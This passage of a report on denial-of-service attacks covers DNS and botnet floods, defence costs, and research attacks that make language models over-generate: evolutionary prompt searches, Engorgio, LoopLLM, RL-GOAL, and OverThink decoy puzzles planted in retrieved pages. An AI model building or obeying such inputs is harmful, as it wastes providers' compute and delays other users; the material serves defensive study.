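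At the worst moments, the services lost between 1% and 95% of these test queries. The B service, which had a single site, lost the most, followed by H, which had one main site and one backup. Services with more sites generally stayed easier to reach (correlation of $R^2 = 0.87$), but they usually also have more total capacity, and the study could not separate the two effects. The A service had only five sites but, according to its operator, Verisign, answered all its regular queries throughout, so the number of sites was not decisive on its own.

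Some services had sites that failed while their other sites still had spare capacity. At the K service, the London site lost contact with nearly all the measuring devices routed to it, and Frankfurt with about half. Of the devices that moved to another site, 70–80% went to Amsterdam, which kept answering, but its typical response time rose from about 30 milliseconds to 1 second on the first day and almost 2 seconds on the second. Other devices received only an occasional reply because their internet providers kept routing them to London, even though the same service was working normally in other cities.

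The attacks also affected servers that were not targets. Two server sites for .nl, the Dutch national domain, received almost no queries during both attacks, apparently because they shared a data centre or a link with root servers. Other .nl servers handled the queries instead.

Rate limiting also helped. The A and J services received queries from 895 million different addresses, most of them presumably forged, which would defeat a simple limit per address. But the 200 busiest addresses sent 68% of the queries, and Verisign said that limiting repeated replies had suppressed 60% of its responses. This saved outgoing bandwidth, which matters because a DNS reply can be much larger than the query. Moura and colleagues estimated that, at the upper end, about 35 gigabits per second of queries produced 150 gigabits per second of replies across all the services.

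There were no known reports of ordinary users noticing the attack. The resolvers that look up names for users cache earlier answers and try another root service if one does not reply. The L service, which was not attacked, received queries from 6 to 13 times as many addresses as usual, which suggests that resolvers were switching to it. *DDoS Attack Has Varying Impacts on DNS Root Servers* (Xu, 2016) reported that in June 2016 attackers flooded all 13 services at once, each with about 10 million packets a second. The effects again differed between services.

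### Mirai and the Dyn outage

Whether a provider absorbs a flood depends on what the customer is worth to it as well as on its capacity. In September 2016, the operators of Mirai, a botnet made up mainly of infected cameras and home routers, attacked the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers computer crime. Akamai, one of the largest providers of denial-of-service protection, had been defending the site free of charge. The flood reached 665 gigabits per second, a record at the time, and Schmidt (2016) noted in the conference talk *Anycast vs. DDoS* that "even Akamai" had given up.

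On 21 October 2016, a botnet of Mirai-infected devices attacked Dyn, a company that answered DNS queries for many large websites. The attack came in three waves, each lasting between 1 and 2.25 hours. Twitter, Netflix, PayPal, GitHub and dozens of other services became unreachable for many people in North America and Europe, although their own servers were working.

Dyn first reported hostile requests from tens of millions of addresses, but later estimated that at most about 100,000 devices were malicious. Much of the remaining traffic came from genuine resolvers that kept retrying after receiving no answer. CoAP's retransmission rules are designed to limit the load from such retries.

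Dyn also had many sites. Its outage differed from the root event mostly because resolvers had less to fall back on. When one root service failed, resolvers could turn to a dozen others, and they already held copies of most of the answers. Many of Dyn's customers had no second DNS provider, and resolvers often discard a website's address within minutes so that it can change quickly. Dyn's spare capacity did not protect these customers when Dyn itself failed. An IoT operator whose devices all depend on one cloud broker is in a similar position, however many servers the broker's provider has.

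### Aisuru, Kimwolf and the record of 2025–26

Mirai's successors are far larger. Yoachimik and Pacheco estimate that the Aisuru botnet had between 1 and 4 million infected hosts in late 2025. Aisuru and its offshoot Kimwolf infected large numbers of cheap Android television boxes. If 2 million devices share a 31.4 Tbps attack, each needs to send only about 16 Mbps, which many home connections allow. Criminals rented out parts of Aisuru for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

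Accounts of the record 31.4 Tbps attack differ on its date. PC Gamer's *'An unprecedented bombardment'* (2026) places it in the "The Night Before Christmas" campaign. However, Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* dates the start of that campaign to 19 December 2025, gives its peak as 24 Tbps, and places the record attack some weeks earlier. Cloudflare's annual review dates the attack to early November, and The Hacker News (2026) also gives November.

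The attack lasted 35 seconds, and Cloudflare's systems blocked it without human help. Some customers route their traffic through a scrubbing centre only after they notice an attack, but 90.6% of the network-layer attacks that Cloudflare blocked in the first half of 2026 ended within ten minutes, often before anyone could have made the switch. Cloudflare sells always-on protection and so benefits from this argument, but an on-demand service cannot stop a 35-second flood.

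The largest recorded attack was about 47 times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs. Cloudflare's stated capacity is still about 16 times that record, so the largest defenders have stayed ahead, but smaller ones have not. Capacity at the victim's end does not protect the networks that carry the flood. Yoachimik and Pacheco cite reports that Aisuru's traffic disrupted US internet providers that were not its targets, because infected devices on their networks were sending so much.

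On 19 March 2026, the U.S. Justice Department announced that it had seized domains and servers used to control four botnets (Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad), which together had infected more than 3 million devices (*Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*). Canadian and German police acted against suspected operators at the same time.

Very large attacks did not become rarer straight away. In its report on the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026) counted 935 network-layer attacks above 1 Tbps, of which 805 came in the second quarter, after the seizures. In the third quarter the number fell to 251. Cloudflare suggests that the police action may explain the fall, but the sixfold rise in between makes this uncertain. (The Hacker News gives a count of 1,824 "hyper-volumetric" attacks for late 2025, but that category also includes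 attacks that are extreme only in packets or requests per second, so the figures are not comparable.)

Small attacks became much more common over the same period. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2026, about three times as many as a year earlier, and 98% of them stayed below 1 gigabit per second. A large network can easily absorb attacks of this size, but they can knock the factory with the 20-megabit connection offline. New botnets have also appeared. Cloudflare attributed 57 petabytes of attack traffic in August 2026 alone to Mirai's descendants, about a fifth of the quarter's total, and the longest of their attacks lasted more than two days.

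All these figures come from a company reporting on its own product. They show how much hostile traffic it identified and blocked, but not how much it missed or whether customers' services slowed down meanwhile.

### Network floods against AI companies

On 8 November 2023, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API suffered repeated outages. OpenAI said it was dealing with an abnormal traffic pattern "reflective of a DDoS attack", and a group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. The company did not publish the volume of traffic or say which part of the service had failed. It had launched several new products two days earlier, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned of instability because demand was far above expectations. An attack and a rush of genuine users may well have overlapped, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

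DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, restricted new registrations on 27 January 2025, just as its app reached the top of Apple's US download rankings, and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks". Existing users could still log in. XLab, a Chinese security laboratory that monitors botnets, reported that attackers had used reflected traffic and floods of web requests that month, and that two Mirai variants, HailBot and RapperBot, joined in on 30 January. If XLab's dates are right, the Mirai variants joined too late to have caused the restriction. DeepSeek released no traffic data that would confirm the account.

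Such attacks now seem routine, judging by Cloudflare's figures. Yoachimik and Pacheco report that hostile web traffic against a sample of leading generative-AI services rose by as much as 347% month over month in September 2025. They give no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from a low base. In the following quarter, AI companies were among the Cloudflare customers hit hardest by the largest floods, along with telecommunications and gaming firms.

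For floods of this kind, an AI company can use the same defences as any other website. Prompts arrive as web requests over encrypted connections. A reflected UDP packet or a half-open connection cannot carry a prompt, so an anycast network can discard it far from any GPU. A web request without a valid account key gets further, but the gateway can still reject it with little computation. None of this depends on the serving hardware behind the gateway or the number of spare GPUs.

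The protection is weaker once hostile requests look like real ones. During the December 2025 campaign, one attack peaked at 205 million web requests per second. If a filter stopped all but one in a million, an ordinary web server could handle the remaining 205 a second. But if each were a prompt that an AI inference service accepted, the service would have to answer more than 12,000 a minute. In the *ThinkTrap* experiments, five specially constructed prompts a minute were enough to cripple a server with 16 accelerators. A botnet would need valid accounts to have its prompts accepted, unless the service also answers people who have not logged in.

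There is little public evidence of a prompt flood against a working service. *ThinkTrap* tested server throughput on a private machine. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's statements do not mention prompts, and Cloudflare's counts of hostile web requests do not separate prompts from page loads. Prompt floods may be rare, or companies may be recording them as heavy use, since a prompt from a paying account looks legitimate until someone examines the pattern.

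## What does one hostile request cost the defender, in packets and in model tokens?

Large networks survive floods because discarding a packet takes almost no work. Answering a prompt takes far more, and published measurements and prices allow a rough estimate of how much.

### The cost of a packet

In *The eXpress Data Path*, Høiland-Jørgensen and colleagues (2018) measured how fast an ordinary server can discard packets. Their system, XDP, runs a small filter program inside Linux's network driver, so it can drop a packet before the rest of the operating system handles it. A single processor core dropped 24 million packets a second, or one every 41.6 nanoseconds (about 150 clock cycles).

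The program dropped every packet in that test. In a more realistic test, it read each packet's headers and dropped only packets sent to a particular port, while legitimate traffic competed for the same processor core. The server handled about 28,500 small transactions a second until the attack reached 19.5 million packets a second, which works out to 51 nanoseconds per hostile packet. Without the filter, 3 million attack packets a second halved legitimate traffic, and just under 3.5 million stopped it.

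The processing time a hostile packet takes up depends on where the system drops it. In Cloudflare's *How to drop 10 million packets per second* (2018), one processor discarded 10.1 million packets a second with XDP, but only about 175,000 when an ordinary application received each packet and ignored it. Even the slower method takes less than 6 microseconds per packet.

Each half-open connection that a SYN flood leaves behind also takes up memory. Eddy (2007), in *TCP SYN Flooding Attacks and Common Mitigations*, put it at over 1,300 bytes in the Linux of the time. For later versions, Cloudflare's *SYN packet handling in the wild* gives 256 bytes, and a 2019 patch on the Linux kernel mailing list gives about 304. At 304 bytes each, a million half-open connections need about 300 megabytes. The server frees that memory when a timer expires, after 75 seconds in one of Eddy's examples.

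A server can use SYN cookies to avoid storing anything for a half-open connection. It encodes the details of the connection in a number that it sends to the client. A genuine client returns the number, and the server rebuilds the connection from it. Some optional TCP features may not work with this method.

### The cost of a model token

A language model uses each of its parameters in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token it processes. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) gives the standard estimate of the number of operations, which counts the prompt as well as the answer:

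$$F \approx 2N(p+n)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $p$ the length of the prompt in tokens and $n$ the length of the answer in tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 billion operations per token, so an answer of 32,768 tokens takes about 4.6 quadrillion operations. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, $N$ counts only the parameters used.

The estimate omits attention, the computation that relates each token to earlier ones. If the model has 64 attention heads in each of 80 layers, attention adds about 30% to the estimate for an answer of this length and very little for a short one.

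During decode, however, the GPU spends more time reading memory than calculating. If each parameter takes two bytes, the GPU reads 140 gigabytes for every step. Akamai puts the memory speed of high-end data-centre GPUs at over 3,000 gigabytes a second, and at 3,000 one step takes 47 milliseconds of GPU time. The parameters would not fit on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, but splitting them among several shortens the wait without changing the total GPU time. The whole answer takes about 25 GPU-minutes, which costs $1.06 at the rate of $2.50 per GPU-hour that *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) assumes.

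This is the cost of a request that has the GPUs to itself. With continuous batching, one reading of the parameters produces a token for every request in the batch, so $b$ requests share the $1.06. In a test by an Akamai engineer, a GPU with a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 34 tokens a second for one user and about 1,041 for 64 users. Larger batches keep reducing the cost per token until arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the batch size at that point as

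$$b^* = \frac{s\,C}{2B}$$

where $s$ is the number of bytes per parameter, $C$ the GPU's operations per second and $B$ its memory speed. For a GPU that performs $10^{15}$ operations and reads 3,000 gigabytes a second, $b^*$ is about 330.

Requests cannot share the KV cache in the same way. In each layer the model stores two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value, for each of its KV heads. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, use the usual formula for the number of bytes per token:

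$$\kappa = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value (KV) heads, a head size of 128 and two-byte numbers needs 327,680 bytes of KV cache per token, about as much memory as 1,080 half-open connections. A request of 32,768 tokens needs 10 gibibytes (GiB), about the same as 35 million half-open connections.

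The GPU also has to read this cache at every step. If the prompt is short, the cache averages 5 GiB during the answer, and reading it takes another 59 GPU-seconds, or about 4 cents. With 130 requests in the batch, each request's share of reading the parameters costs 0.8 cents, so the long answer costs the provider about 5 cents in GPU time.

For 5 cents, a defender could also rent a processor core for an hour (an illustrative price) and use it to inspect and drop 70 billion packets. This excludes bandwidth, which is usually scarcer than processing in a flood.

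### What the attacker pays

The cost asymmetry of a request is the defender's cost divided by the attacker's. A simple packet flood has a low asymmetry in processor time, because the attacker's machine has to build and send every packet that the defender drops. Attackers get around this by using hijacked devices, whose owners pay for the electricity and the connection.

An attacker who needs an account can use a provider's free tier, pay for access or steal someone else's account. The ratios below are for the 5-cent answer, and the prices of accounts are invented for illustration:

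| Attacker | Outlay | Answers obtained | Cost to the attacker per answer | Cost asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free tier | 10 cents to create an account | 20 | 0.5 cents | 10 |
| Paying customer | About 5 cents an answer | Any number | About 5 cents | 1 |
| Stolen account | $10 for the key | 10,000, up to a $500 spending limit | 0.1 cents | 50 |

On the free tier, the provider pays for each answer but also sets the usage limits. If it capped free answers at 2,000 tokens, each would cost about 0.065 cents, and the ratio would fall from 10 to 0.13. The cost falls because a shorter answer takes fewer steps and the GPU reads less cache at each step.

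The paying attacker's figure uses Wang and colleagues' price of $1.50 per million output tokens. At that price, 32,768 tokens cost 4.9 cents, which is roughly what the GPU time for the answer costs the provider. The two amounts are close only when the batch is well filled. With only 20 requests in the batch, the same answer would cost the provider about 9 cents. Storing parameters and cache in one byte per number instead of two would halve the provider's cost.

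An attacker may also have to spend money to find effective prompts. Li and colleagues assume a limited token budget for this search because every trial is a paid query. But the attacker can reuse a successful prompt, which spreads the cost over the whole attack.

A stolen account has the highest ratio in the table, and its owner bears the loss unless the provider refunds the bill. In the provider's records, the requests look like those of a paying customer.

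### Who pays for the delay

The price of an answer does not include the delay it causes for other customers. In the single-queue model from the first section, one extra request of average size delays everyone else by a combined total of

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\cdot\frac{\rho}{(1-\rho)^2}.$$

At 50% utilisation, one more request delays the other customers by a combined total of twice the time it takes to serve one request. At 90% the total delay is 90 times the service time, and at 99% it is 9,900 times. If serving a request takes ten seconds, one more request at 90% utilisation delays the other customers by a total of 15 minutes. A provider that charges by the token charges the same price at every level of utilisation.

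Wang and colleagues found that an attack's cost in dollars had little to do with the damage it did. They ran several attacks against an 8-billion-parameter model on a server using vLLM, a popular serving framework. Without an attack, the average TTFT was 0.15 seconds. One attack, which sent 4,613 prompts designed to produce long answers, cost $1.18 and did not increase the average TTFT. Another, which sent 73 prompts timed to keep the KV cache nearly full, cost $0.42 and raised the average TTFT to 36 seconds.

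The cheaper attack depends on a full cache, because a long answer does little harm to other users while there is spare memory. Once the cache is full, new requests have to wait, and a few more tokens can force the scheduler to evict a request that is already running. If an attacker pays for 100 extra tokens and they evict a 10,000-token request, the server may have to process that whole request again. The attack cost about 40% less when legitimate traffic was already heavy, because other customers had filled much of the cache.

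These results are for a default configuration with no memory limit per customer, and Wang and colleagues expect such limits to weaken the attack.

An attacker who pays the full price can still leave other customers with hardly any answers. Eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes each have at most 500 gigabytes left for the KV cache after loading the 70-billion-parameter model. About 93 of the long answers, at different stages of completion, would fill that space. If each ran at 30 tokens a second, together they would cost the attacker $15 an hour, which would cover most of the $20 an hour the provider pays to rent the server.

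### What the gateway cannot know

Dropping a packet takes nearly the same amount of work every time, but a prompt that the gateway admits may produce an answer of ten tokens or 30,000.

The memory that a request occupies varies even more than its price. An answer of $n$ tokens, written at $v$ tokens a second from a short prompt, lasts $n/v$ seconds and holds $\kappa n/2$ bytes on average. Multiplying the two gives its total use of memory over time:

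$$M \approx \frac{\kappa\,n^2}{2v}$$

An answer of 32,768 tokens costs the customer 66 times as much as one of 500 tokens but uses about 4,300 times as many byte-seconds of GPU memory. At 30 tokens a second, it occupies a growing share of the cache for 18 minutes. The server cannot shift this burden to the client the way it can with SYN cookies, because even though the client has the text of the conversation, the server would need to process all of it again to rebuild the cache.

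Running out of cache does not necessarily produce an error either, whereas an MQTT broker with no free connection slots turns clients away. The Akamai engineer's 20-gigabyte GPU had room for about 38,800 tokens of cache. When 32 users each sent a 4,000-token prompt, the prompts needed 128,000 tokens in total. About nine requests started within a few seconds, while the rest waited up to about 55 seconds. Every request eventually succeeded, so a monitor that counted only errors would have missed the problem.

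A provider could use a second, smaller model to judge each prompt before admitting it. By the formula for computation, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 trillion operations to read a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The 70-billion-parameter model needs 210 trillion to read the same prompt and write 500 tokens. Refusing 13 prompts in this way would take as much computation as answering one. The difference is much larger for a firewall, which can discard millions of packets for the work of serving one demanding web request.

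The second model might not recognise the attack, either. A perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, can catch hostile prompts made of odd strings of words found by automated search. Wang and colleagues also used plain-text prompts, which read like ordinary requests and pass such a filter. These raised the average TTFT of a 12-billion-parameter model from 0.13 to 98 seconds, at a cost of $0.67. Legitimate users may also send short prompts that lead to very long answers, such as a lawyer's request for a detailed comparison of two contracts.

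### Earlier attacks with expensive requests

None of these difficulties began with language models. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, attacked programs by choosing input that their algorithms handled badly. Many programs store data in a hash table, which uses a quick calculation to distribute items among a large number of "buckets". Normally each bucket contains only a few items, so finding one is fast. If an attacker chooses $n$ items that all belong in the same bucket, the program has to compare each new item with all the earlier ones, and the total number of comparisons is

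$$0 + 1 + \dots + (n-1) = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

For 100,000 items, that is about 5 billion comparisons. Crosby and Wallach loaded roughly 100,000 strings into the programming language Perl, which took two seconds with ordinary strings and almost two hours with strings chosen to collide. They also attacked Bro, a program that monitors networks for intrusions, using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem. After six minutes, Bro was dropping as much as 71% of its traffic.

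Like hostile prompts, the colliding strings looked harmless one at a time, and the work needed to process them varied by three orders of magnitude. But the extra work in Perl served no purpose, and Crosby and Wallach could recommend universal hashing, which prevents attackers from predicting which items will collide. Engineers can make inference more efficient too, but writing 30,000 tokens will still take far more computation than writing 300.

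In 2023, attackers found a way to send requests using fewer resources. HTTP/2, a widely used version of the web's protocol, lets a browser make many requests over one connection, and servers commonly allow 100 at a time. In the Rapid Reset attack, the client cancelled each request immediately after sending it. Cancelled requests did not count towards the limit, so the client could keep sending more, even though the server had often already begun work on the cancelled ones. Google described this as an "exploitable cost asymmetry", according to Phoronix's *HTTP/2 "Rapid Reset" DDoS Attack Disclosed By Google, Cloudflare & AWS*.

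Cloudflare's *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset* (2023) reports that a single packet carried 525 requests in a reproduction of the attack. The real attackers used only 20,000 machines to send Cloudflare's network 201 million requests a second, or about 10,000 per machine. About 1% of requests to Cloudflare failed during the first wave, with brief peaks of around 12%. Kiner and April's *Google mitigated the largest DDoS attack to date* (2023) reports that Google recorded a peak of 398 million requests a second.

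Cloudflare responded by counting cancellations and closing connections that made too many. It also reduced the limit on simultaneous requests to 64, which broke some legitimate web pages because browsers had assumed they could send 100. Cloudflare then raised the limit to 100.

MadeYouReset, a variant of Rapid Reset that appeared in August 2025, exploited servers that failed to keep track of the requests they cancelled themselves. Forster, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) wrote in *MadeYouReset* that Cloudflare's defences against Rapid Reset already stopped the attack. Writing for the CERT Coordination Center, Cullen recommended that other servers limit how many cancellations they send.

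Counting cancelled requests works here because legitimate browsers rarely cancel hundreds at once. It is harder to detect abuse by counting long answers, because many customers want and pay for them.

A closer precedent is the encrypted handshake on early secure websites. A client could make the server perform a computationally heavy decryption while doing very little work itself. No better algorithm could remove the server's work, because the security of the connection depended on it. Researchers proposed making the client solve a computational puzzle first. Crosby and Wallach thought this reasonable for operations that inherently require heavy computation, but not where the real problem was a poor algorithm. By that test, puzzles would also be reasonable for inference, since its computation is inherent too.

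They also describe a simpler safeguard, in which a DNS cache stops searching a bucket after 100 entries and treats the name as missing. A model service can likewise limit the length of an answer. The DNS cache can then look the name up elsewhere, but a customer whose contract comparison stops halfway has paid for an answer of little use.

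## How can a short prompt make a model do far more work than usual?

A limit on answer length caps the work that one prompt can cause, but most answers end long before they reach it. When Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LoopLLM*, gave ordinary prompts to 12 open models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the answers averaged between 188 and 353 tokens. The limits in those tests ranged from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. If $\bar n$ is the usual length and $n_{\max}$ the limit, an attacker can multiply the output by at most

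$$\frac{n_{\max}}{\bar n}.$$

A model that usually generates 298 tokens and has a limit of 8,192 can produce at most about 27 times its usual output. The multipliers researchers report therefore depend partly on the limits they chose for their experiments.

### Sponge examples

Research on such inputs began before chatbots were popular. In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues looked for inputs that are no longer than normal but make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. For text, they tested translation models and models that classify or interpret sentences.

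A short text can make a model do extra work in two ways. Unfamiliar strings split into more tokens than familiar ones. In one example, a 16-letter word becomes four tokens when spelled correctly and seven with a single typo. The text can also make the model produce a very long translation.

The search works like selective breeding. An attacker starts with a pool of random sentences, measures the energy or delay each one causes, keeps the top tenth, and recombines and alters them to make the next pool. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the work directly, and an attacker without one can time the replies.

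On one English-to-German translator, sponge examples raised the energy per input from 28 to 875 joules, a factor of 31, while random strings of the same length raised it by 36%. A model that only judged whether a sentence was grammatical used 11% more energy at that length, because it doesn't generate long outputs. Inputs that raised GPU energy 41-fold on the translator they were optimised for raised it only 1.8- to 2.8-fold on three others.

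Shumailov and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service, without knowing what model it used. Inputs of 50 characters raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. The 6,000-fold increase probably exaggerates the effect. Translators on the researchers' own GPU took at least 53 milliseconds for ordinary text, so Azure's 1-millisecond baseline may reflect caching, which the researchers suspected Azure was doing. Against a baseline of 53 milliseconds, the increase would be about 110-fold. The researchers timed only their own requests, sent one at a time, so the experiment does not show that any other customer had to wait.

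Under the search's assumptions, nobody limited the attacker's requests. A run with a pool of 500 inputs and 50 rounds needs up to 25,000 queries, which would take almost 42 hours at ten a minute. A rate limit would slow the search, but not the later reuse of the inputs it finds.

### Models on phones and sensors

Image classifiers were much harder to exhaust. Shumailov and colleagues tested several, including MobileNet-V2, which is designed for battery-powered devices. The most demanding images they found raised its energy use from 85.1 to 87.5 millijoules, or about 3%. The other classifiers showed similarly small increases.

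These models shrink or crop every image to the same size and then perform a fixed sequence of calculations, so an attacker cannot make the sequence longer. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and the hostile images gave them fewer to skip. The energy figures come from a simulation of such a chip. On a real GPU, the differences were too small to measure reliably.

For a battery-powered camera, a 3% increase matters far less than a denial-of-sleep attack, which raised the power draw a thousandfold in the earlier sensor example. Attacks may raise energy use more on chips that save more energy on easy inputs. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) covers such attacks on spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons communicate in pulses, and estimates the energy per input on the Loihi-1 chip.

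An attacker can also tamper with a model before anyone installs it. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) examines manipulating training so that the model uses more energy with little loss of accuracy. The attacker needs access to the training process but does not have to run a computationally intensive search for a hostile input.

A phone that runs a language model faces the larger risk, because the length of the answer varies. Shumailov and colleagues propose measuring the energy or time that ordinary inputs need and stopping any run that exceeds a threshold. They expect this to be enough to protect the battery in many cases. It is less suitable for a self-driving car, where returning an error instead of a decision could be dangerous, so they recommend designing such systems for the worst case.

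### Answers that do not end

A language model ends an answer by producing an end-of-sequence token. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Engorgio, an attack that uses the model's parameters to adjust a 32-token prompt so that this token is less likely at every point in the answer. The attacker therefore needs a copy of the target model or a close relative, which is realistic for the many services that run open models.

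Dong and colleagues tested 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and outputs became roughly 2 to 13 times as long. The average output of Samantha, a chat model with a limit of 4,096 tokens, rose from 314 tokens to 3,952.

The attack was less reliable at higher "temperature", the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At a temperature of 0.1, 98% of answers from a chat model called StableLM reached the limit, but at 0.7 only 33% did. For Samantha, with a limit of 1,024, the share fell from 90% to 24%.

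Prompts made for one model often worked on a related one, but the success rate varied. Prompts made for the chat model Vicuna made 96% of Koala's answers reach the length limit, while those made for LLaMA-7B, the base model for both, did so for only 21%. The test only paired models from the same family, so it provides little evidence about unrelated commercial models.

LoopLLM makes a model repeat itself. Once the model has repeated a phrase a few times in its own answer, the most likely continuation is to repeat it again, and the end-of-sequence token becomes improbable. Repetition in the user's prompt is not enough, because chat models tend to ignore it. The attack therefore uses the model's parameters to find a short prompt ending that makes the model start repeating itself.

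On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average answer grew from 298 to 7,439 tokens, close to the limit of 8,192. Across the 12 open models, 46% to 100% of the prompts succeeded. But Li and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if at least 3 of its 16 attempts reached the limit, so these percentages overstate how often a single attempt works.

The same caution applies to their results on commercial models. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, prompts developed on two Llama 3 models succeeded 43% of the time on DeepSeek-V3 and 37% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average answer grew by a factor of 2.7 on DeepSeek-V3, from 341 to 927 tokens, and by a factor of 2 on Gemini, from 437 to 894. An attacker without a copy of the model can still get longer answers, but the attack loses much of its effect.

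When Li and colleagues tried Engorgio on their 12 chat models, at most 10% of its prompts succeeded on any model. They suspect that chat templates, the hidden text that separates a user's message from the answer, weaken the attack. However, Dong and colleagues had designed Engorgio to allow for templates. Temperature may explain part of the disagreement, since Dong and colleagues' main results for chat models match their results at a temperature of 0.1.

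A server can stop an answer when the same token repeats too many times in a row. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this cut the success rate of single-token loops from 93% to 14%, but loops of longer phrases still succeeded 76% of the time, down from 79%. A perplexity filter on the prompt does not help much, because LoopLLM's repetitive prompts can have lower perplexity than ordinary ones. Li and colleagues suggest monitoring how predictable the answer becomes, because loops are much more predictable than normal text. The check would have to run throughout the answer, and they expect it to add substantial computation.

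### Requests for long answers

Anyone can ask a model for an endless answer, without having a copy of the model or searching for a special prompt. Chat models mostly do not comply. In Li and colleagues' tests, such requests made answers 27% to 82% longer on average. Dong and colleagues found that such requests often shortened chat models' answers. Samantha's answers, for example, fell from 314 to 173 tokens.

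A task that needs a long answer is better at making a model do extra work than an instruction to keep writing. Such tasks include explaining many concepts or solving complicated logical problems, and Wang and colleagues used plain-text prompts of this kind to fill a server's memory. An attacker does not need to tailor these prompts to a particular model's parameters.

### The over-generation benchmark

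Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, compared attacks by people who can see a model's replies and know how it splits text into tokens, but have no access to its parameters. They measured the over-generation factor (OGF), which divides the length of the answer, $L$, by the model's context window, $C$, the amount of text it is designed to handle at once:

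$$\mathrm{OGF} = \frac{L}{C}.$$

If the window is 4,096 tokens, an answer of 8,192 tokens has an OGF of 2. Manu and colleagues let the models write far past the window, which commercial services normally do not allow. If a service stops every answer at the window, the OGF cannot exceed 1. The OGF is therefore more useful for testing whether a model stops by itself than for predicting the load on a real service.

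The first attack, EOGen, is an evolutionary search over prompts of three to seven English-like tokens. It gives each prompt a score that rises with the length of the answer and falls if the prompt is long or the answer ends early. It keeps the higher-scoring half of the pool and recombines those prompts. The table gives the average OGF for each type of prompt and, in brackets, the share of answers at least as long as the context window. Answers could be up to four times as long as the window.

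| Type of prompt | Phi-3-mini | LLaMA-2-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOGen | 1.39 (52.1%) | 0.47 (17.4%) | 0.49 (13.3%) |
| EOGen, added to an ordinary instruction | 0.74 (25.3%) | 0.58 (25.4%) | 0.59 (23.7%) |
| Request for endless text | 0.96 (33.3%) | 0.40 (12.2%) | 0.19 (5.7%) |
| Repetition, counting and similar tasks | 0.54 (14.0%) | 0.32 (11.5%) | 0.27 (9.4%) |
| A few random words | 0.51 (13.9%) | 0.42 (14.0%) | 0.50 (16.3%) |
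| Ordinary instruction | 0.27 (4.0%) | 0.23 (4.7%) | 0.24 (5.4%) |

The search had a clear advantage only on Phi-3. On DeepSeek-Coder, random words did slightly better than EOGen alone. The LLaMA-2 and DeepSeek-Coder versions in this test were base models, which lack the extra training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Base models often write too much even without an attack. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the base version of LLaMA-2-7B reached a 1,024-token limit 69% of the time on ordinary prompts.

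The second attack, RL-GOAL, trains a small neural network to write prompt openings of up to 64 tokens. The network receives a target length, sees how long the resulting answer is, and gets a higher reward the closer it comes to the target. Manu and colleagues trained it only against LLaMA-2-7B, then ran it 1,000 times on each of four models with a cap of 16,384 tokens:

| Model | Average length without attack | Average length with RL-GOAL | Increase | Answers reaching the cap with RL-GOAL |
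|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,477 | 8,342 | 5.6 times | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-2-13B chat | 369 | 2,055 | 5.6 times | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 2,687 | 11,061 | 4.1 times | 46.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,671 | 3,113 | 1.9 times | 0.3% |

The chat model's answers grew by the same factor as those of the model that RL-GOAL had trained on, and stayed shorter only because they had started shorter. Manu and colleagues nevertheless describe the chat model as comparatively robust, because none of its answers reached the cap.

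On LLaMA-2-7B, the average time to generate an answer rose from 40 to 289 seconds. Phi-3 had the highest average OGF, 2.70, although RL-GOAL had never trained on it. The benchmark includes no model with at least 30 billion parameters or a context window of at least 32,000 tokens, so its results may not apply to the large models behind commercial services.

### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write a series of intermediate tokens before they answer. Providers charge for these tokens but often hide them, so a short reply may have taken a lot of work to produce. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) shows that planting a decoy puzzle in a web page or document that the model reads can prolong this stage.

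The attacker puts a puzzle in a page that an application may retrieve, and an innocent user sends the request that triggers it. The application retrieves the page to help the model answer the user's question, and the model works through the puzzle as well as the question. The reply contains no obvious trace of the puzzle, so the user has little reason to be suspicious. The attacker needs to be able to edit something the application reads and to test puzzles on the target model or a substitute, but does not need the model's parameters.

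A model can do more work on a puzzle that people find easier. Three reasoning models averaged 8,923 reasoning tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but 21,080 on Sudoku. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model reasons longest when it can check many small steps and go back to correct mistakes.

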